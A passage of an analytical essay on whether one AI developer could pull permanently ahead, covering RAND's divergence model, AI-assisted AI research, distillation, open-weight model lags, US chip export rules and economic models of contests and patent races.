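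βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

The left side is the strength of the deployment loop, and the right side is the strength of catch-up. If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, the right side is negative and the lead always grows.

RAND illustrates the model with several made-up cases. In its "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, while λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both −0.2. Because βρ (0.81) is greater than λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> (0.04), the gap grows even though the follower catches up fairly quickly on each measure alone. In the "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both lambdas are −0.25. Here βρ (0.005) is less than λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> (0.0625), so the leader and follower converge.

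The hardware loop has its own equation:

- yearly change in *h* = μ*y* + λ<sub>h</sub>*h*

Here *y* is the income gap, μ (mu) is how strongly extra income increases hardware, and λ<sub>h</sub> is negative because the follower builds data centers too. When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the technology equation. The lead then grows if βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ), provided investment responds quickly to income.

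Under the same assumption, the equations imply these long-run rates for three of RAND's cases:

| Case | βρ | λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Gap doubles in 1 year | Gap doubles in 4.5 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Gap doubles in 5 years | Gap halves in 32 years |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Gap halves in 4 years | Gap halves in 3 years |

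In the "stable gap" case, only a shortage of chips stops the leader from pulling away. Raising μ from 0.05 to 0.07, so that the leader turns slightly more of its extra income into hardware, would be enough to make the gap grow again. Even without that change, the gap would take 32 years to halve, so the follower is hardly in a normal competitive market.

### What the simulations tell us

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. It varied the leader's head start from three months to two years and tried both fast and slow investment. In each setting, the two sides converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs. Between 39 and 62 percent of runs ended with the leader at least a hundred times richer within 20 years. The rest had barely begun to diverge after 20 years, with the leader on average only about 30 percent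 richer.

Ninety-six percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, meaning that technology reinforced itself. Most of the others depended on the hardware loop. The deployment loop alone produced only two of these runs, mainly because a leader that deploys AI so quickly soon runs short of hardware.

These shares depend mostly on the range RAND chose for λ<sub>x</sub>, so they are not probabilities. RAND drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in five-eighths of draws, and every one of those draws diverges.

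About 2,500 of RAND's 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing technology, and 1,942 of those, or about 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 percent. As a rough estimate, someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that technology will reinforce itself should therefore expect about a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap, compared with 51 percent across all runs. The model is much more useful for estimating what would follow from self-reinforcing technology than for estimating how likely it is.

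RAND calculates the top of the range, 0.5, from an estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency every six months and an assumption that automated research would make this four times as fast. It also assumes that half of the gain matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of it stays with the leader, while the rest spreads to the follower. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the result would be about 0.2.

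The calculation also doesn't quite match the equation. In the calculation, the leader gains about 65 percent on its rival every year, however far ahead it already is. The equation multiplies λ<sub>x</sub> by the gap, so the leader gains faster as its lead grows. This makes little difference to the conclusion at the top of the range, since even the steady rate would put the leader's technology a hundredfold ahead in a little over nine years. In general, though, the equation makes large leads grow too quickly.

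RAND also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong attempt to restrict the leader's chips, infrastructure and research prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. If research is driving the gap, it is too late by then to take away the leader's customers or slow its construction of data centers.

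The leader and follower in this model are countries or economic blocs, so its results don't carry over directly to companies. Frontier developers buy chips from the same suppliers and hire each other's staff. A developer with weak sales can raise money from investors or a parent company, which makes the hardware loop less decisive than it would be between two economies. RAND also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. If a larger gap gave the follower more to copy, the lead would eventually level off, though possibly at a very high level.

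### AI that helps to build AI

Whether λ<sub>x</sub> could become positive depends on how much AI contributes to AI research. It already contributes a great deal to the programming. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In March, the company asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high.

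When individuals work faster, the whole company speeds up by less, because some steps still take as long as before. If programming takes up half of a project and becomes eight times faster, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem because people can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

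Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step without seeing what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But at moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

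*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with outside experts on designing experiments. The eight AI research problems included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The experts and models planned experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

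On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it needed less than half the chip time to get equally good results. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between problems. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

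If the two trends held in frontier research, a developer with a model three months ahead of its rival's could reach a given result in half the chip time. With equal chip time, however, its final result would score only about 15 percent higher. A lead would therefore help a developer much more to quickly reach results that experts can already achieve than to surpass them.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the problems may have been too short or too conventional to require new ideas. Two models became about half as efficient when the researchers hid the scoring method, which is more worrying for automated research, though with only four problems this could be chance. Real research often lacks a clear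 score, and *TasteVal* didn't test whether models could choose a worthwhile problem.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better experimental judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that eight small problems represent research on thousands of chips.

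Models do less well on ordinary professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, including planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the requirements on average. Newer models came out within weeks, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model yet met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

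However, a model can speed up research without replacing a researcher. The newsletter Latent Space reported in September 2026 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An intern needs somebody to choose the problem and check the work, and the other evidence suggests that these models need roughly the same help. Together, the results make it very likely that AI is speeding up AI research. But they don't show that λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, because the leader would have to gain more than its rivals, and all the leading developers now have models that can assist capably with research.

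### The dispute over a sudden takeoff

Narayanan and Kapur call it highly implausible that one developer will suddenly pull away through self-improving AI. They leave most of the argument to a longer paper, but point out that such a jump would have no historical precedent. They also note that the leading developers have adopted each major method of building models at nearly the same time. In any case, they say, many investors and policymakers don't want to bet on such a takeoff and need a plan for a world without one.

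The lack of a precedent is fairly weak evidence against a takeoff, because no earlier technology could do research on itself. The need for a plan is a good reason to study ordinary competition, but it has no bearing on how likely a takeoff is. A lead can also become permanent without growing suddenly. In RAND's simulations, the runs with self-reinforcing technology that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to get there.

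Developers have stayed very close together, which is much better evidence. This evidence comes partly from years when people did nearly all of the research, but developers have remained close since AI took over most of the programming at Anthropic. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in October 2026, and that Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February. If partly automated research already favored the leader strongly, at least one of these companies should have been falling behind. The index can miss a lead that a developer keeps to itself, but such a lead would normally show when the developer released its next models.

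Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. An automated researcher could become extremely good at raising test scores without a similar gain in abilities that are harder to score. If so, a developer might lead in automated research and still have little improvement to offer customers.

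*AGI companies won't profit from AGI* goes further and predicts that self-improvement will push developers toward identical products and zero profit, the Bertrand outcome. This could happen if several developers automated their research at about the same time and then ran into the same limits. But before they reached those limits, differences in hardware would matter more than they do now. Anthropic expects that once AI can do all the research, the availability of computing power will largely determine the pace of progress. A developer with the same model as its rivals but twice as many chips could then run twice as many experiments, and its rivals couldn't make up the difference by hiring better people.

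## How rivals catch up

In RAND's model, a lead fades when rivals catch up faster than the leader can pull away. How quickly they catch up depends on two factors that the economist David Teece identified for innovation in general in 1986, and that Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2025). The first is whether a company can keep what it has learned to itself, which economists call *appropriability*. If it can't, the second is whether it controls *complementary assets*, which are other things rivals need to profit from that knowledge, such as factories, distribution or data. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, partly because of their brands and distribution.

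Azoulay and colleagues think AI developers can keep many details secret for a while, but not well enough to shut out capable rivals for long. They expect complementary assets to protect the leaders better than secrecy will. These assets include the chips and software for training models, the capacity to serve customers, training data, safety expertise, benchmarks and user feedback. They predict that a few large companies will control these assets and that newcomers will mostly build applications.

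Some of these assets are much harder to get than others. Anyone can run a public benchmark, and feedback from users hasn't yet given any developer a clear lead. Chips, however, are a barrier. The processors that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices. If chips are the main barrier, developers that can afford them should catch up quickly, and others more slowly.

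### What passes from one developer to another

Published research is the most open channel. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Patents do little to prevent copying, because much AI research is too abstract to patent and the field moves too fast for patent examiners to keep up. Developers protect their work mainly by keeping details secret. Papers also tend to omit the practical knowledge needed to train a large model, such as which settings to try and how to fix a failing run. Leaders benefit from published research too, and Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that some ideas, including the transformer, save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. Publishing such an idea can help the developer with the most chips more than it helps those trying to catch up.

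Researchers who change employers take their practical know-how with them. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with early genetic engineering, where the science was public but newcomers still needed long apprenticeships with the pioneers. A new hire can't bring the old employer's chips, or lawfully bring its data and code. Developers try to keep their researchers with confidentiality agreements and high pay. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Researchers move in both directions, so the richest developers probably gain at least as much from hiring rivals' researchers as the developers that are behind.

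Sometimes learning that something works is enough to help a rival catch up. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced their own versions within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Followers learn from such releases that the effort is worthwhile, but they still have to find a method and train a model. If training takes three months, the leader gains three months even on a rival that understood everything on the first day. A developer can keep rivals from learning what works only by hiding its results, which is difficult while it is trying to sell models and raise money.

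Open-weight releases give rivals the most at once, because they get a finished model. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, the weights leaked online. By the end of that year, close to 30 percent of new language models from startups and academic groups built on Llama or its direct descendants. These groups saved the cost of the initial training, but they got neither the training data nor the chips to build a better successor. Since the most capable models are closed, open weights mainly help companies that are far behind. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a developer that wants to stop rivals from using them has to keep them private. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model.

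### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights.

Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a small model cannot learn everything the larger one can do. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

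Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower come close to the leader's broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. That reduction would not be enough for MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to come close to Anthropic, which spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the two combined. The evidence is thin, and the apparent reduction ranged from several-fold on one science benchmark to at least a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a leader, because a distilled model misses much of what the stronger one learned by trial and error, and the follower still has to do some of that training itself.

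The most prominent dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create K3, and threatened sanctions. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to changes in its architecture. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when K3 appeared. That was too little time to build a model on Fable's answers from the start, but enough to use them in the last stages of training, so both sides could be partly right.

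Developers try to detect and block accounts that collect outputs in bulk. They also hide their models' reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November, cites unnamed insiders who say these safeguards have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. One of them says Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. A leader's safeguards protect it less when another company sells a nearly equal model that is easier to copy.

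### Measured lags

There is hardly any lag among the leading US developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

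This single example is weak evidence that the two companies are equal. One may have needed far less computing power than the other, or may be able to solve much harder problems. Nearly simultaneous releases don't show that the companies found their proofs at the same time, since a company can hold a finished proof until a rival is about to publish. Ties also attract more attention than problems that only one company solves.

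Open-weight and Chinese developers, largely the same companies, are months behind the frontier. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in the years before. It rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one.

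Other tests show longer lags. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, used nine benchmarks, including two that developers couldn't have trained on. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI has since done the same in *Open-weight models*.

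| Source | What it tested | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 8–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
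| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The most reasonable estimate for late 2026 is probably that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to eight months. The four-month figure understates the gap because open-weight models do worse on private tests and because it leaves out unreleased closed models. The eight-to-ten-month figure may be too high. Some private benchmarks test open models through outside hosts, which may run them badly, and the questions in a few were at least partly exposed to closed developers.

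Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI finds that US models are pulling further ahead of Chinese ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But that comparison covers closed models only up to February 2026, so it doesn't show how long followers will take to match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

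### Benchmarks and practical work

Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that at its release K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading US models when AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether it could turn software flaws into working attacks. That result comes from a single benchmark with only 41 tasks, so CAISI gives K3's score an unusually wide margin of error.

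In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats K3's release ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly such leads can shrink. The joint test is better evidence about Amodei's estimate because it measured hacking, which most of K3's headline results did not.

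The lag may also depend on the length of the task. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert around 20 hours. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has few tests of this kind. Still, a longer lag on long tasks would make sense if followers train mostly on short problems with checkable answers, the kind most benchmarks contain. Closed developers also have more business customers, and learn from these customers' work where their models fail. *How far behind are open models* suggests for these reasons that the lag in real work is even longer than on private benchmarks, but labels this as speculation.

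A model can be months behind and still be good enough to sell. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth. A follower can therefore start taking a leader's customers well before it matches the leader's best model. The lag on the hardest tasks matters more for the race to build the most capable model.

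### Chip limits as a brake

The US government controls Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, the most important complementary asset. Since 2022, exporters have needed a license to send chips such as Nvidia's H100 to China. Chinese companies responded by renting chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

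A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this renting. Suppliers now need a license if they know advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China more computing power than about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can also require permission. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity. That earlier advice may give companies grounds to challenge the rule.

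Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent computing power from overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects this six-month interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. K4 might then arrive around mid-2027. This account comes from one anonymous source and describes the worst case. The cutoff is also incomplete, since some data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

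Longer intervals between releases increase a developer's average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. Suppose a developer is four months behind on the day it releases a model. Six months later, just before its next release, it is ten months behind, so its average lag is seven months. With a year between releases, the lag grows from four months to 16 and averages ten. K3 went through the early part of such a cycle. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that newer models had pushed it from third place to ninth by mid-September.

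Chip limits and safeguards against distillation slow different stages of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards affect the later training that improves an existing model, so they delay the next few updates. Limits on computing power affect the huge initial training runs for new flagship models. A chip shortage also makes models harder to run. A few days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot acknowledged users' feedback that the model was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that limited access to chips is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights. Foreign hosts that can buy Nvidia chips then run the models instead.

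The limits also encourage Chinese developers to find substitutes. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expects it to be clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan thinks the gap will widen at first but that China's industry could become less vulnerable to export controls over time.

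### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but not how much more the leader can do today. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 already had 60 points.

If progress accelerates, a constant lag in time means a larger gap in capability, as in Kokotajlo's example of a six-month delay. scaling01 estimates that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower eight months behind is two doublings behind, so if it can complete tasks that take a person four hours, the leader can complete 16-hour tasks. If the length instead doubled every two months, the same lag would be four doublings, and the leader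 could complete 64-hour tasks. With a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *D* months, the leader can complete tasks 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times as long as the follower can.

The data don't clearly show this happening yet. On Epoch AI's index, the followers were three months and about seven points behind up to October 2025, and four months and eight points behind in early 2026, so each month of lag corresponded to about two points in both periods. Later figures from Artificial Analysis look worse for the followers. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 18-point gap was twice June's, but Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the real change was probably smaller.

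AI could shorten a follower's lag by helping it work out how the leader got a result and write the code to reproduce it. The training run would be harder to shorten, particularly for a developer with too few chips.

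## How the winner's prize changes spending and effort

A developer that is months behind will keep trying to catch up only if it can still win something worth the cost. In an ordinary market it usually can, because a slightly better model brings in slightly more sales even if a rival's model is better still. But if two drug companies each spend $1 billion on the same compound and one patents it a week before the other, the slower company may earn nothing. Several economic models describe competition for a prize like this, and they differ on whether firms that fall behind give up.

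### Spending in a contest for 100

The simplest model resembles a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket and nobody gets a refund. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced it to study companies that spend money seeking favors from government. Economists call a formula that turns rivals' efforts or arrival dates into each one's chance of winning a *contest success function*. In Tullock's version, a firm that spends *x* wins with probability

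*x*<sup>*d*</sup> / (the sum of every firm's *x*<sup>*d*</sup>)

Here *d* is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning the whole prize. When *d* is 0, spending makes no difference to the chance of winning. When it is 1, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win.

Suppose three equal firms compete for a prize of 100 and decisiveness is 1. If all three are spending *x*, one more unit of spending raises a firm's chance of winning by 2/(9*x*), which is worth 100 times that. Firms keep adding money until the last unit just pays for itself, at *x* = 22.2, so together they spend 67. More generally, Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, shows that *n* equal firms spend a total of

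*d* × (*n* − 1)/*n* × the prize

When three firms compete for a prize worth 100, their total spending is 33 at a decisiveness of 0.5 and 100 at 1.5. At 1.5, they spend as much as the prize is worth and expect no profit. Adding rivals raises total spending but reduces what each firm spends. At a decisiveness of 1, two firms spend 25 each and ten firms spend 9 each.

The calculation no longer holds above 1.5. *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* (Schweinzer and Segev, 2008) shows that three firms spending equal amounts would then lose money on average, so each would do better by spending nothing. But if they all spent nothing, any one of them could win the prize by spending almost nothing.

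At the extreme, whoever spends the most wins for certain. Economists call this an *all-pay auction*, because the losers also pay their bids. A firm with a predictable bid would lose to a rival that bid one dollar more, much as a seller in Bertrand competition loses its customers to a rival that charges one cent less. Firms therefore have to vary their bids unpredictably. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, find that equal rivals together spend the value of the prize on average and expect no profit. With two firms and a prize of 100, each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100, so their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize half the time.

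### Winner-take-all and winner-take-most

If the winner instead gets 60 and the other two firms get 20 each, every firm receives at least 20. They compete only for the winner's extra 40, so their spending falls to two-fifths of what it was.

| Decisiveness | Total spending if the winner gets all 100 | Total spending if the firms get 60, 20 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 13 |
| 1 | 67 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 40 |

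Losing is also much less damaging when the prize is divided. At a decisiveness of 1, a firm that loses the winner-take-all contest is down 22. A firm that loses the divided contest spends 9 and receives 20, so it makes a profit of 11 and could stay in business even if it lost repeatedly.

This example unrealistically assumes that the losers get their 20 even if they spend nothing. An AI developer that stopped training models would soon have little to sell. If firms also have to compete for second place, the gap between second and third matters too. Schweinzer and Segev model this by applying Tullock's formula again to the firms that haven't yet won a prize. With prizes of 50, 50 and 0, their equations imply total spending of about 42 at a decisiveness of 1. That is more than the 27 from prizes of 60, 20 and 20, although the top prize is smaller. In a market with room for only two developers,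 firms could therefore spend more to avoid coming third than to come first.

When firms are equally strong, a single prize for the winner produces the most spending. This isn't always true when some firms are stronger than others, because a weak firm may give up and a strong one may then win with little effort. A second prize gives the weak firm a reason to compete.

Differences in cost can push firms out of a contest. If two developers pay $1 for a unit of computing power and a third pays more than $2, Corchón's equations imply that the third should spend nothing at a decisiveness of 1. All-pay auctions exclude firms over smaller differences. If all three firms value the prize differently, the one that values it least never bids, even if it is only slightly behind the second. The two stronger firms also spend less when they are unequal. If the prize is worth 100 to one and 80 to the other,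 they spend a combined 72 on average, which is less than two firms that both valued it at 80 would spend.

Many more than two companies are spending heavily on AI models. This suggests that the contest isn't close to an all-pay auction, that the companies expect something for coming second or third, or that they disagree about who is ahead.

Gan also assumes a divided prize. In the baseline scenario, the winner gets two-thirds of the industry's value and the other two developers get a sixth each. Gan's assumption about how fast developers race fixes only the product of decisiveness and the prize's share of industry value, so a smaller prize with higher decisiveness could produce the same speed. Similarly, in Tullock's formula, firms spend a total of 27 whether the contested prize is 40 at a decisiveness of 1 or 80 at a decisiveness of 0.5. Total spending alone is therefore not enough to work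 out how large a prize the firms think they are competing for.

### Patent races

Tullock's contest leaves out time. Economists added it in models of *patent races*, where spending more makes a discovery likely to come sooner. Suppose two firms each have a 2 percent chance of making the discovery in any month. They are equally likely to win, and the discovery takes about 25 months on average. If one firm spends more and raises its monthly chance to 3 percent, it wins 60 percent of the time and the average wait falls to about 20 months.

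In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, firms pay for their research at the start. Each firm generally spends less when another rival enters, because it is less likely to win. In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay as they go until somebody wins. Each firm then spends more each month when a rival enters, because the race will probably end sooner and raising the monthly budget costs less in total than it would with fewer rivals.

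AI developers pay in both ways. They can stop paying for short-term computing power fairly quickly, but they can't easily leave long contracts. Unlike a failed drug trial, a data center is still useful to a company that loses, which can use it to serve customers or rent it to another developer, as SpaceX has done with Anthropic. Losing therefore costs less than in either model.

In these early models, a firm's past research gives it no advantage. A company that has searched for two years without success has the same 2 percent chance of succeeding next month as one that started this morning with an equal budget. In their 1983 article *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected that this isn't really a race, since nobody can get ahead. They studied what happens when firms build up experience and can see each other's progress.

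### Why a follower might give up

Suppose a discovery takes exactly ten months of work, costs 6 a month and earns the first firm to finish a prize of 100. A firm working alone would make a profit of 40. If firm A starts a month before firm B and neither can work faster, then after nine months A needs to spend only 6 more to collect 100, so it will certainly finish. B can work this out in advance, so it never starts, and A's one-month lead gives it a monopoly.

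Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can happen even when discovery depends partly on luck. In their model, a firm's chance of success each month grows with its experience. B drops out if the race isn't profitable for two firms and A always has more experience, even though B's chances may be almost as good as A's. A would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, so B expects to be the one that eventually has to leave.

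The result holds only if B cannot overtake A. Suppose the race has two stages, a basic breakthrough followed by development. B then has a reason to stay, because it may make the breakthrough first and take the lead despite having less experience. B also has a reason to stay if A learns of B's progress only after a delay, because B can pass A before A responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, B gives up, as in the original result.

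Frontier AI has had both of these features. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 opened a new stage in which rivals that were behind on the older methods could compete. Developers also keep unreleased models secret, so none knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. Close followers have kept going, which is unsurprising under these conditions. Companies such as Inflection and Adept did give up, but rising training costs can explain that even without a race.

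If AI research came to depend mainly on the leader's own models, followers would have much less chance of overtaking. Like firm B, followers that saw this happening should then stop spending. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) compares a secure leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which only has to keep the others from passing. A decisive lead could therefore reduce the pressure on the leader to hurry, and competition would be most intense just before anyone gained such a lead.

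Other models support the idea that competitors try hardest when a race is close. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie paired volunteers in simulated patent races and found that they invested the most, on average, when tied.

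### Why a follower might try harder

A leader can also cut its spending when its past work already gives it a good chance of success, which gives a follower a chance to catch up. In the model in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), a firm's success depends on both its current spending and its accumulated knowledge. If each addition to a firm's knowledge helps less than the one before, the follower always spends more than the leader. If each addition helps more, as it might when AI improves itself, the follower tries to catch up only once it has built up enough knowledge of its own.

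A leader may also have existing sales to lose. Suppose it earns 60 a year from its current product, and a new product would earn 100 but make the old one worthless. The leader would gain only 40 by inventing it, while a challenger with no sales would gain 100. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that this effect makes the leader invest less than a challenger when nobody can be sure of making the discovery. The leader keeps earning its 60 until somebody does, so it has less reason to hurry.

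Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. They assumed that whoever spends the most is certain to get the patent, and that the old product can still compete with the new one. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but if a challenger won the patent and entered the market, each would earn 35. The monopolist would lose 65 if the challenger won, while the challenger would gain only 35, so the monopolist outbids it.

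Neither set of assumptions fits AI very well. Spending the most doesn't guarantee the best model, which favors Reinganum's result. Gilbert and Newbery's result is weaker here because no frontier developer has a monopoly to protect. But the replacement effect is probably weak too for a company like Anthropic, because its customers leave old models within months anyway and it loses few future sales by replacing them. Google may have more reason to hesitate, since an AI answer can take the place of a search page full of advertisements.

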